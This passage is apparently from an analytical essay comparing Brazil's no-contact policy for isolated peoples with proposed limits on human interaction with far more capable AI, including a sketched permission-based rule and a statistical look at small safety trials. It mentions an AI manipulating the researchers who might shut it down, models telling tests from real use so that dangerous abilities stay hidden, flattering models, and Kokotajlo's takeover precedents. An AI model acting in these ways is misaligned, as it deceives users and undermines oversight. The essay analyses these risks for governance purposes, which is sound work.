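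Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November 2025. Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths had already given the company strong reasons to act, but it also cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if its content filters worked perfectly. Of all the limits here, this comes closest to the sertanistas' conclusion that contact itself was harmful, though the company treated the harm as an open question. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories. Character.AI checks users' ages itself, and teenagers it turns away can go to another chatbot.

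California considered a stricter version for every company. A bill, AB 1064, would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless the product was not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, the day he signed SB 243, because he feared it could amount to a complete ban on minors' use. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the company may exclude useful products along with dangerous ones, because nobody can easily show that a chatbot open to any topic will never do harm.

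### Advice to use chatbots less

No law limits how long a healthy adult may talk with an AI. Some people worried about AI safety therefore advise individuals to minimise their direct use of chatbots. They argue that chatbots seem able to trigger psychosis in an unknown share of users, and that later models will be more persuasive. Influence grows with time spent together, which is why timeshare sellers want hours alone with a customer. An AI with bad aims might also try to distract or destabilise the researchers most likely to shut it down.

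The clinical cases and the month-long experiments on attachment support parts of this, but the eight-week test of covert political persuasion does not. There is no evidence that a chatbot has deliberately targeted researchers in this way.

Critics reply that chatbots are too useful to give up. Some also think the harm can occur without hostile intent, because a model can accidentally worsen a delusion by matching its user's mood and playing along with a strange story. If they are right, the likely remedy is for developers to make models less flattering, but users can still be harmed in the meantime.

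Another objection is that the scenario is narrow. An AI able and willing to attack people's minds through chat would probably have other ways to act, which avoiding chatbots would not stop. This is a good reason not to rely on personal abstinence as protection against a hostile AI. It is a weaker argument against abstaining to avoid gradual, unintended effects, which most of the evidence concerns.

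Critics also pointed out that some chatbots forgot each conversation and so could not build up influence over months. That defence is weaker now that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry information from one conversation to the next.

A more relaxed view is that chatbots are like Ouija boards, which give back what the players put in but can still frighten them badly, and that people who find a conversation disturbing should simply stop. This is sensible advice for people who are disturbed, but someone who feels that only the chatbot understands them has no reason to follow it.

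People who want to keep the benefits have suggested restricting the form of the interaction instead. Users could set time limits and stick to text rather than voice or video. A weaker model could rewrite a stronger one's answers before anyone reads them, which might make them somewhat less persuasive, though nobody seems to have tested this on a far more capable system. People could also favor tools that produce code or formal proofs over conversational ones. A proof checker can verify a theorem regardless of how persuasive the model that wrote it is, but there is no equivalent for personal advice, such as whether to leave a marriage.

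## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Most existing limits on AI address particular dangers, such as sexual content for minors or help with cyberattacks, whereas FUNAI's rule treats contact itself as the danger. Whether such a rule could suit far more capable AI depends partly on who would fill the roles of FUNAI, the isolated peoples and the outsiders.

| | Contact with isolated peoples in Brazil | Interaction with far more capable AI |
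|---|---|---|
| **Who is vulnerable** | The isolated people | People in general, beginning with the developer's staff |
| **Who is stronger** | Brazilian society and its government | The AI, and for now the company that can switch it off |
| **Who decides** | FUNAI, under the Constitution and the courts, unless the people come out themselves | The developer first, then each user |
| **Who enforces** | Protection fronts, police and Indigenous neighbours | Mostly the developer, with some regulators and courts |
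| **How harm travels** | Infection, violence, loss of land, dependence on outside goods | Persuasion, flattery, attachment, dependence on advice |
| **Can it be undone?** | Not the deaths or the loss of isolation, though populations can grow again | Unknown for lasting effects on people; a company can withdraw a model it runs itself, but not one it has published |

The right-hand column describes systems that nobody has built yet, so parts of it are guesses. The stronger side in that column includes the developer as well as the AI because, for now, developers can switch off their own models. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a developer could still switch off an AI far more capable than the developer's staff.

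### Why people take the isolated peoples' place

Other writers have compared the arrival of AI to a first contact, usually with humans as the weaker side. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists "first contact with aliens" among the common comparisons for AI. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) opens with a scenario in which alien spaceships will reach Earth in 2040, after intercepting everything humans have broadcast. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, compares humanity to Aboriginal Australians when British settlers seized their land. The essay is about AI taking control of resources and institutions. That is a larger fear than the fear that talking with AI might change people, but humans are the vulnerable party in both.

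The comparison can also be reversed, with AI as the newly contacted group and people as the intruders who question it, retrain it and put it to work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith comes close to this comparison in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He wishes people could approach new kinds of mind with care and curiosity as well as fear, and describes a film about a diver who visited a wild octopus every day until it reached out and touched his hand. He thinks some AIs may deserve moral concern. But he sets the colonial comparison aside, explaining that by an "Other" he means something beyond oneself, such as nature or a friend, rather than a colonised or oppressed group.

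The reverse reading, in which AI is the isolated people, fits poorly when the worry is harm to people. An isolated people had its own society, land and language before contact, and may be able to return to them if outsiders leave. A model has no earlier life to return to, because developers made it, largely out of human writing. Leaving it alone would mean not running it. A rule that protected AI from people might also lead developers to test it less, although protecting people requires more testing. Brazil's policy doesn't help much in deciding whether people can wrong an AI, though that is a serious question.

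Carlsmith's other film, about Timothy Treadwell, is more useful here. Treadwell spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska and treated them as friends, until one killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. A man who helped clean up the site said Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in costumes. Carlsmith expects the opposite problem with AI, which will look human on the surface without being human, because developers train it to seem that way. Isolated peoples in Brazil could see that the men coming up the river were strangers, and many hid or fought. A chatbot writes in its user's language and draws on what the user said last week, so people get less warning that they are dealing with something unfamiliar.

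### What the two cases have in common

Both cases involve unequal power, but the inequality has different sources. The Brazilians who contacted isolated peoples had guns, steel tools, greater numbers and immunity to their own diseases, but they were not more intelligent. A far more capable AI would be better than people at intellectual work itself, possibly including judging whether people should trust it.

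Even so, such an AI may not be superior in every way. In 2018 Breakthrough Listen, a project in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), asked four scholars of Indigenous studies what its scientists should know about making contact. In *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement*, Atalay, Lempert and colleagues (2021) objected to the project's talk of "advanced civilizations", writing that excellence at one thing, such as sending signals over long distances, does not mean advancement in anything else. Likewise, an AI that proves theorems nobody else can prove may still give bad advice about a marriage, and a user impressed by the theorems may follow it.

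In both cases, people can do harm without meaning to. Possuelo brought doctors and a helicopter to the Arara, but some of the Arara still died. Atalay told the SETI researchers that good intentions can be disastrous if nobody pays careful attention to the impact. Similarly, a developer that trains a chatbot on users' approval may unintentionally produce one that flatters users and takes their side in every quarrel.

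The parallel is weaker on reversibility. A contacted people cannot get its isolation back, but the changes of opinion in the AI experiments mostly faded within months, and a person can close an account. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is harder to reverse because anyone can keep a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that nobody can recall a model released this way and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

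Informed consent is a problem in both cases. FUNAI cannot ask isolated people about contact without contacting them. A person deciding whether to spend a year talking with a far more capable AI could ask earlier users, but the first users would have nobody to ask. After the year, they would judge the experience with a mind the AI had helped to shape. They might sincerely approve of a change they would have refused beforehand.

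Outsiders also profit from contact. In Brazil they were mostly rubber barons, ranchers and road builders. In Peru, where the government also had a policy of avoiding contact, tour operators sold tickets for "human safaris" to see isolated people on a river bank, according to *The Prime Directive* (Michaud, 2015). Similarly, AI companies earn money when people use their models, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the flattering model was the one people most wanted to use again.

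Profit can undermine a promise of restraint even when the people who made it are sincere. In *First contact with aliens could end in colonization and genocide*, Shorter, TallBear and Lempert (2023) give the example of James Cook, whom the Royal Society helped send to Tahiti in 1768 to observe Venus crossing the sun. The Society forbade him any colonial activity, but the Crown had ordered him to map and claim land on the way home, and his voyage led to the dispossession of Indigenous peoples across Oceania. They write that explorers are rarely independent of their funders. An AI safety team has the same conflict of interest when its salaries depend on sales of the model it is testing.

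### Disease and persuasion

Infection was the largest single danger after contact, and a conversation with AI does not transmit infection. If contact and AI cause harm in largely different ways, the death rates from Brazil cannot be used to estimate how dangerous AI is. Under Hesse's test, the comparison could extend only to harms that infection did not cause.

One person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others if none of them is immune. At that rate, a single visitor could infect 15 people in a village of 180, and those 15 could infect everyone else, all within about a month. A short meeting is enough to start an outbreak, which then spreads to people who never saw an outsider.

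Opinions pass between people too, but usually less efficiently. Suppose an AI persuades n people directly, and each newly persuaded person goes on to persuade r others on average. If r is less than 1, the total number persuaded is:

N = n / (1 − r)

If each persuaded person persuades an average of 0.2 others (r = 0.2), then persuading 1,000 people directly leads to 1,250 persuaded in total, where the spread stops. The 0.2 is only an illustration, because the persuasion trials did not measure how far people passed their new opinions on. If r were 1 or more, the total would keep growing until too few people were left to persuade, as in an epidemic.

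An AI's influence hardly needs to pass from person to person, though, because one model can talk with a hundred million people directly. A town that drinks from one contaminated well might be a better comparison than an epidemic. Everyone there is exposed to the same thing at about the same time, whether or not they ever meet. The comparison also suggests a different remedy, since the town would normally clean the well or dig another before telling people to stop drinking.

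The comparison with epidemics may still hold in one respect. Some people died of hunger and neglect because everyone around them was ill at once. Similarly, if nearly everyone came to rely on the same few AI models, too few people might keep the independent judgement to notice an error the rest had absorbed. No study has shown this happening, and people still learn from many other sources.

Outsiders have also done enormous damage by means other than disease. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, looked at three conquests to see whether a small AI could take over the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down an empire of several million. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually had about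 a thousand European soldiers and fought richer states that sometimes had more cannon.

Readers objected that smallpox was a major cause of the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague. Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' success to modest technological advantages and diplomatic skill. They found out who resented whom, made alliances and knew which promises they could break. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 Indigenous allies, whom the Spanish later betrayed.

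Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. They also involved cannon and hostages, not only talk. But they make it harder to argue that contact is dangerous only when it spreads disease. Cortés's allies had good reasons to fight the Aztecs, and each alliance probably looked sensible at the time. Kokotajlo imagines something similar happening with AI, where people who take its advice defeat people who don't, and the AIs end up in charge. A trial that measured each user's opinions and loneliness would not detect that shift in power.

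Dependence on outsiders is the part of the Brazilian and Peruvian record that could most plausibly apply to AI. Dozens of Yora died after their carers went on leave. Losing access to AI does not appear to do such damage so far. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, ChatGPT users were, if anything, slightly less lonely after the longer break. Losing access could become more harmful if people gave up skills or institutions they could not quickly rebuild.

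### Developers make the AI they bring people into contact with

The biggest difference between the two cases is that developers build the AI whose effects people fear, so they can change it. FUNAI could not change the measles virus or stop loggers and ranchers from wanting land, and separation was one of the few tools it had. A developer can train a model to flatter less, or set it to a cooler tone as Kirk and colleagues did. It can also slow the model down, which removed the AI's lead over practised debaters.

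*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* presents a scenario with alien spaceships in 2040, in which readers consider whether they would rather meet a compassionate civilisation or one expert in manipulating people until they are addicted or subservient. Nobody on Earth could choose which aliens were coming, but AI developers have some influence over what kind of AI they create.

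Fixing the model is often a better remedy than refusing contact. If a model harms people by agreeing with everything, making it less agreeable would also protect users who would have ignored a warning. A rule against unnecessary interaction makes the most sense when developers do not know what to fix or will not fix it.

Building an AI already involves contact, however. Developers train models on vast amounts of human writing, so a model has learned a great deal about people before anyone uses it. Then people have to test it. Shorter proposed in the 2018 statement that contact is a phase rather than a single-day event. Shorter and colleagues describe it in their later article as a series of events that "starts with planning". They count even listening for alien signals as part of contact, and compare it to eavesdropping.

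A broad definition of contact may stretch the word too far for Brazil, where the difference between watching from an aeroplane and walking into a village can be a matter of life and death. For AI, the broad definition is useful because it includes contact before release. By release day, a developer has chosen what the model learns from and what behaviour to reward, and its staff may have worked with the model for months. A safeguard that applied only to the public would miss the people exposed first, who also decide whether to release the model.

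The SETI researchers do not seem to have taken the advice seriously. TallBear told Undark, in *Decolonizing the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* (2022), that some of them were dismissive and talked among themselves during the presentation. Breakthrough Listen's account of the workshop, in *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2019), mentions "the pitfalls of analogies of 'contact'" in a list of topics. The group's one practical recommendation was that the project write a statement of research ethics. Five years later, Shorter and colleagues found no such statement on its website, only a commitment to transparency.

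An AI developer also combines roles that different groups in Brazil usually held. Like the road builder, it wants to expand into new areas and has investors to repay. Like the missionary, it has many staff who believe they are bringing people something good, and they decide which values the model will express. Like the protection agency, it has safety staff who decide who may use a model and when.

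Brazil has combined these roles, with bad results. In the 1970s FUNAI was supposed to protect Indigenous peoples while also clearing them out of the way of highways, and it later put a former missionary in charge of its unit for isolated peoples. AI companies have some outside assessors, but these have limited access, and the company still makes the decision.

### Not building it at all

FUNAI could not prevent the existence of the outside society it was keeping away from isolated peoples, but people can still choose not to create far more capable AI. Not creating it would prevent harm from contact with it more surely than any limit on its use.

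Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitored those above 10²². The ban would constrain developers immediately, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because these would let developers make stronger models with the same amount of computing.

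Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have major drawbacks. The world would give up useful abilities, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and the treaty could open some routes to authoritarian control. They also admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting because even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Someone who fears only that AI will weaken people's judgement would need a different argument for a measure this drastic.

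In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) instead proposes capping the computing power used to train and run AI, and ruling out systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Developers would still make powerful tools that lacked at least one of the three. People would have few reasons to confide in a superhuman system that only designs proteins, for instance.

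Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote of AI in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Walker and Hill had argued much the same about contact with isolated peoples. David Hill replied that a government can refuse permission to those who seek contact. His reply also has some force against Amodei, whose company is helping to develop the technology. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that few firms can make, which gives governments a place to intervene.

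A single developer has limited power to prevent human contact with far more capable AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. FUNAI had a similar problem when it stopped its contact expeditions, because missionaries and loggers still went in. A company that declines to build a dangerous model avoids doing the harm itself, but people may soon encounter such a model built by someone else.

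A treaty against new models would also leave existing ones in use, as Scher and colleagues intend, so it would not help people whom today's chatbots already harm. Limits on building and limits on interaction therefore apply to different systems, and a government could adopt either without the other.

### Making something without understanding it

The builder argument depends on developers knowing what they have made, and they know it only in part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what happens inside AI models, explains that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Amodei repeats his colleague Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for that growth and then have trouble explaining the result.

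According to Amodei, Anthropic had found over 30 million "features", or recognisable concepts, inside one medium-sized model by 2025. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean researchers had found at most about 3%. He hoped that such methods could reliably detect most of a model's problems by 2027. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described a gap between what models can do and how well anyone understands their workings, and warned that it might widen as models grow.

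Developers can change an AI model without fully understanding it. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, and Kirk and colleagues could turn a model's warmth up and down without knowing everything else inside it. But they first had to suspect that warmth mattered. Developers can't adjust a trait they haven't noticed, and a precautionary rule is meant to guard against the effects they have missed.

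According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities until after release. Diagnosing measles doesn't pose this problem, because the rash is the same whether or not a doctor is watching.

Some philosophers think the unfamiliarity goes deeper. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes AI systems as aliens that people have built, "simultaneously alien and familiar". *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that advanced AI may come to think in distinctions that people do not share, and recommends understanding these where possible and containing them where not. If so, developers have less of an advantage over FUNAI's field teams than it first appears, even though they made the AI, because the field teams were at least dealing with other humans, who get hungry, fear for their children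 and can explain themselves once someone learns the language.

Researchers can examine a model in ways they could not examine people. They can stop it, copy it and study its internal activity without holding a long conversation with it. FUNAI's nearest equivalent is aerial photography. Malik (2011) describes in *no contact* how flights over the Javari Valley confirmed the existence of a group of about 200 people from three clearings and four large houses. Better tools for looking inside models might let developers learn more about them while exposing fewer people to them.

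There is also a moral reply to the builder argument. A developer's power to change a thing, or not to make it, seems to increase their responsibility for what it does. Somebody who digs a pit in a path owes more to passers-by than somebody who finds one. Atalay and colleagues asked the SETI researchers, as the ones seeking contact, to accept responsibility for protecting those they contacted from "your contagions, influence, and societal interruption". They were writing about extraterrestrial life, but they counted influence as a harm of contact alongside disease.

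Aguirre would turn a duty of this kind into law through strict liability, which would make developers of the most dangerous systems pay for harm even if nobody could prove carelessness. Developers would then have a reason to investigate effects they might prefer not to know about. Strict liability would work best for harm that a victim can recognise and trace. A user whose judgement had slowly come to match a chatbot's may not recognise this as harm, and so would be unlikely to sue, just as such users seldom complain now.

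A duty to make AI safe differs from a duty to keep people away from it. A developer could make AI safe by finding and fixing the problem. A duty to keep people away becomes reasonable while the developer does not know whether there is a problem, especially if the people exposed gain little from early access.

### The weaker side has to hold back

In Brazil the stronger party restrains itself. The state has police, aircraft and a budget, but the policy requires it and its citizens to stay out. Isolated people may set spikes on a path, but they could not keep out a determined government. With far more capable AI, nobody can count on the stronger party to hold back, so the people at risk would have to limit their own contact with it.

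Science fiction has often imagined powerful beings choosing to avoid contact with weaker ones. Michaud recalls Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), in which superior beings hide from younger worlds so that those worlds keep their independence of mind. This concern closely resembles the worry about AI, and it doesn't involve disease, as contact with isolated peoples does. Michaud asks whether a more powerful intelligence would follow such a rule, and suspects that the answer is complicated.

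A well-designed AI might choose restraint itself. India could easily land officials on North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants drive visitors away, but it leaves the islanders alone because it has come to respect their refusal. An AI with similar values might encourage people to think for themselves and might decline to settle questions that people ought to decide. Relying on such restraint would mean trusting the AI's values before anyone had a dependable way to check them.

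For now, developers stand between the public and the AI, and they can restrain the stronger side, as the Brazilian state does. But they face a temptation that FUNAI's field staff mostly do not, because the public wants contact and is willing to pay for it. Almost nobody in the forest is disappointed when FUNAI's staff stay out, whereas a company that withholds a model disappoints customers who may have good uses for it. Some of those customers may be ill or in trouble and have no better source of help.

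### An unknown danger

When the sertanistas met in 1987, they had buried people who died after contact, and doctors could name the diseases responsible. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how interacting with a far more capable AI would affect people, and the evidence on weaker systems is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports early signs that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and that a small share of companion-app users become lonelier and less sociable. These effects are concerning, but far less severe than the deaths in the Amazonian epidemics.

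The same report calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that fail or do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage. Brazil adopted non-contact only after decades of deaths had shown that contact was dangerous. If a rule for AI is meant to prevent harm without waiting for that kind of evidence, its supporters have to accept that it will sometimes restrict something harmless.

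Smith and Traphagan went further, recommending extreme passivity in any first contact (summarised in *SETI in 2020*, 2021). The case for passivity is weaker for AI, because waiting could leave a patient without a useful diagnosis, whereas waiting does little harm when the contact is a signal from a distant star.

Precedents alone cannot make up for the missing evidence, because the conclusion depends heavily on which one a writer picks. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected many possible precedents for superhuman AI, including the spread of humans among other species, past inventions and defective products. His estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which precedents he used and how he combined them. He also cautioned that biological causes of extinction may differ from those involving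 AI.

One objection to arguing from precedent is that it leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other with its favourite precedent. A defender of AI could respond to the example of the Panará by citing the printing press or the telephone, which also exposed people to many new influences and did not destroy them. But those inventions carried other people's words and could not themselves adapt the words to each person.

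A precedent can be useful even when it fits poorly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* found that scholars often use nuclear history in ways that don't require it to resemble AI, such as learning what will not work. Brazil's policy may be most useful in the same way. Its lapsed orders, unfunded bases and compromised officials show how a rule limiting contact can fail, and they would be relevant even if talking with AI turned out to be far safer than contact that exposes isolated peoples to measles.

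### No forest to go back to

FUNAI protects isolated peoples by marking a boundary around their land and guarding it. Human contact with AI has no such boundary, since people encounter it at work, at school and on their phones, and those who avoid chatbots still read what chatbots have written. AI could be kept out only of places that someone already controls, such as a classroom or a company's laboratory.

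People are also not starting from isolation, since more than a billion already use AI. It is too late to prevent first contact with AI in general, but how people will meet systems much stronger than the ones they know is still undecided.

Earlier exposure to weaker AI might help. Epidemics in Amazonia became less deadly as time passed after contact, and people who have caught a chatbot inventing a court case may be harder to fool next time. But exposure could also make people too trusting, since repeated sessions made people in the *Tailored to you* experiment slightly more willing to take a chatbot's advice. Someone who has taken good advice from an AI for ten years may be less guarded when a much more capable one arrives, and it will probably come as an update to an app they already trust.

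## What a rule for AI modelled on Brazil's would say

FUNAI's policy sets out when to stay away from isolated peoples, when to make contact, how to watch them from a distance and what to do when contact happens anyway. A rule for AI could adapt each part. Nobody appears to have published such a rule, so the version below is a new proposal. It would apply to far more capable AI from the first day its developer's own staff use it.

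| Part | In Brazil | For far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Default** | Isolated peoples live freely without contact | Nobody uses the system without a current permission |
| **Necessity** | Proof that a group can no longer withstand invasion | A written case that people need the interaction and no safer route exists |
| **Exceptions** | Danger to survival, or contact the people seek | Assessment, urgent need, long-term studies with volunteers |
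| **Observation** | Flights, satellite images, traces on the ground | Automated tests before anyone talks with the system |
| **Unplanned contact** | Contingency plans and health teams | A plan for leaks and early releases, with care for users |
| **Who decides** | FUNAI's specialist unit | A public agency that earns nothing from AI use |

### The default and the test of necessity

Funai (2026) guarantees isolated peoples their freedom and traditional activities without requiring contact, under its current internal rules. A default like this matters most when officials do nothing. At Massaco, it gave people decades to grow in number. But the use-restriction orders that protected other groups could lapse if officials did nothing.

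A rule for AI should make permissions expire rather than restrictions. A developer would need a current permission for every group of people using the system. An agency could then block a useful system indefinitely by failing to act, so it should have a deadline for answering requests, and developers should be able to appeal to a court.

The necessity test goes back to the sertanistas' meeting in 1987. The meeting's final document, quoted in *Antes sós do que mal acompanhados* (*Better alone than in bad company*; Rodrigues, Albertoni and Mendonça, 2020), allowed contact only when a group could demonstrably no longer withstand the ranches and invasions closing in on it. Anyone who wanted contact had to prove that the isolated people themselves needed it. The "public utility" exception that Lula vetoed in 2023 would have let the state count its own needs as well.

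An AI developer would have to show that the interaction serves the people exposed, or the public, and that a weaker system could not do the job. Expected sales would not count. A company's request to let 5,000 employees use a new model for their email would fail, because an older model can already write email. A request for twelve engineers to check whether the new model follows instructions would pass, because that is part of assessing the model.

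Developers already write documents that could include a necessity case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for structured safety documentation before any leading model continues reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A safety case argues that a risk is acceptable, while a necessity case would also have to explain why anyone should take it.

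### Who may use the exceptions

According to a resolution by Brazil's National Human Rights Council, the country's policy allows contact with isolated peoples only in the most exceptional circumstances. Rodrigues and colleagues accept two exceptions: a proven threat to a group's physical or social survival, and contact that the isolated people seek themselves. The second would exempt most use from a rule for AI, since more than a billion people already use AI, mostly by choice. A narrower exception would let adults volunteer for long studies in which somebody checks on them regularly.

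An exception can also fail without any change to its wording. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, FUNAI's president issued an ordinance that allowed contact if it was essential to an isolated group's survival, which sounds close to the 1987 test. Instituto Socioambiental's *Em meio a crise do coronavírus, Funai edita portaria que ameaça isolados* explains that, until then, only the specialist unit could authorise contact. The ordinance gave that decision to regional coordinators, nearly all of them political appointees, according to Brasil de Fato's *Contra regra interna, Funai libera acesso a indígenas isolados* (2020).

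An AI company could do the same by keeping a strict policy but moving final approval from its safety staff to its product team. The rule should therefore name the office that decides and treat a change of office as a change to the rule.

Exceptions should also limit what happens after contact begins. Rodrigues and colleagues advise health teams to leave births, aching muscles and small wounds to the people's own healers and to concentrate on illnesses that contact brought. They warn that handing out painkillers freely can quickly create dependence. Likewise, a hospital with permission to use an AI system for difficult diagnoses should not also offer it to patients as a companion.

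### Watching from a distance

FUNAI learns a lot about isolated peoples by flying over their land and examining camps they have abandoned. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would learn as much as it could about a system before anyone talked with it.

OpenAI has begun to do something like this. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the users' identities, have the new model write the next reply, and look for bad behaviour in the replies. In tests on GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

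Outsiders can't see a company's private conversations, so OpenAI also tested whether publicly shared chats could be used instead. Its researchers had doubts beforehand, because people may not share their most sensitive conversations and the public chats were several years old.

This method can't show how a new reply affects people, because the user in the old conversation never reads it. The satellite studies had a similar gap, since they could miss a people who stopped gardening. Researchers can see that a model flatters, but not what a year of flattery does to someone. Some human exposure is therefore necessary, but it should come after the automated tests and be limited to questions researchers can't answer with those tests.

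### A plan for contact nobody planned

Jabur notes in *A «halfway» policy* that health measures became part of FUNAI's work after contact only when the policy changed in 1987. A 2018 ordinance called for a guide to writing a contingency plan for every confirmed isolated group, but in 2020, more than a year later, FUNAI and the health ministry had still not published it, according to Instituto Socioambiental's *O que está em jogo com a nomeação de um missionário*. FUNAI's 2026 rules make one office responsible for writing, updating and carrying out these plans.

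Ethnoground's *The Decade of Contact* (2017) gives another reason to prepare for contact. Roads, mines and farms were bringing outsiders closer to isolated peoples, who were also becoming more curious about them. Similarly, a thief might leak an AI system, a rival might release one without warning, or curious employees might use one for unapproved purposes.

The developer's plan would state who can withdraw the system, how to reach the people who used it, and who will pay for their care and for checking on them in later years. It should also cover the effects of the withdrawal itself. Many Yora died when their carers left. Losing a chatbot is far less dangerous, but people who depend on one may need help if a company switches it off overnight. An agency could test compliance by asking for a rehearsal and for proof that the money is set aside.

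### An agency with nothing to gain

FUNAI's worst decisions came when people with a stake in contact controlled it. In 2020, the government put a former missionary in charge of FUNAI's unit for isolated peoples. Brazil's federal prosecution service, the Ministério Público Federal, then asked a court to annul the change to FUNAI's internal rules that had allowed his appointment. At AI companies, the conflict of interest is financial. Researchers and other employees told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety.

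The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI must follow rules on conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods. These rules are useful, but an agency would also need the power to refuse permission. Its budget should not rise with AI sales, and its staff should wait before taking a job with a developer. The budget also has to be large enough, as FUNAI's unfunded bases show, because an agency that cannot afford its own tests will end up relying on the developer's.

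The people affected should have a say too. CTI (2025), an organisation that works with Indigenous peoples, reported that FUNAI had revived its advisory council on isolated and recently contacted peoples. Angela Kaxuyana, who represents the Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil on the council, said it also needed changes to increase Indigenous participation. An AI agency could reserve seats on a similar council for users and for the employees who try new systems first.

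### What a clean test of 3,000 people would show

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 3,000 people for a month and none of them suffers serious harm. If everyone has the same probability p of harm, and one person's harm does not affect another's, the probability of seeing no harm among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

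(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if none of n people is seriously harmed, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of serious harm is about 3/n. For 3,000 people the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which among a billion users would mean up to a million people seriously harmed. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when many were reporting series of operations without a single death. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explained that after no cases among n patients, three cases among the next n would be quite possible.

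The test leaves any number up to a million plausible, including zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such upper limits in later decisions out of caution can backfire. They recommend starting from everything already known about the risk.

The estimate depends heavily on what is assumed before the test. Statisticians have several standard ways to represent having no prior knowledge. After this test, one gives a best estimate of about 333,000 people harmed per billion, and another gives about 167,000. If earlier models had harmed one person in 100,000, and that evidence carried as much weight as a study of 100,000 people, the estimate would be about 9,700 per billion, barely changed from 10,000 before the test. But experience with weaker models may be a poor guide to a system far more capable than any before it.

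The limit of 0.1% also depends on several assumptions:

- **The participants resemble the users.** Suppose 1% of users are especially vulnerable and the system seriously harms one in 20 of them. That comes to 500,000 people per billion. A trial that screened out vulnerable people would find none of this harm, however many participants it had.
- **The researchers notice every case.** If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%.
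- **People are harmed independently.** If harm comes in clusters, for example among friends who encourage each other's delusions, 3,000 people provide less evidence than the formula assumes.
- **The system and its use stay the same.** A clean result for half an hour a day says little about six hours a day, or about the model after an update.

The test also puts an upper limit on the risk for only one month. If the risk were the same every month, the limit for a year would be about 1.2%, or 12 million people per billion. A larger test would lower the limit, but to get it to one in 100,000 per month, the developer would need to test 300,000 people and find no serious harm among them.

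Adding participants cannot make up for a test that is too short. Testing 36,000 people for one month gives as many person-months of use as testing 3,000 people for a year, but it will miss any harm that takes six months to develop. In the experiments on warm chatbots, for instance, a stronger desire for AI companionship appeared after four weeks of use but not after a single conversation.

By the estimates that Rodrigues and colleagues give, the Panará population had already fallen by at least two-thirds before official contact in 1973, so a one-month study that began then would have missed most of the deaths.

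Long tests also need a comparison group, because over a year some of the 3,000 people will become seriously ill for unrelated reasons.

### Answers that somebody can check

The necessity test would be easiest to pass where people can use a result without talking to the system. For example, a mathematician can state a theorem, the AI can return a proof, and a separate program can check every step. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* describes such a system and notes that people would hardly need to interact with it. The page is from If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence.

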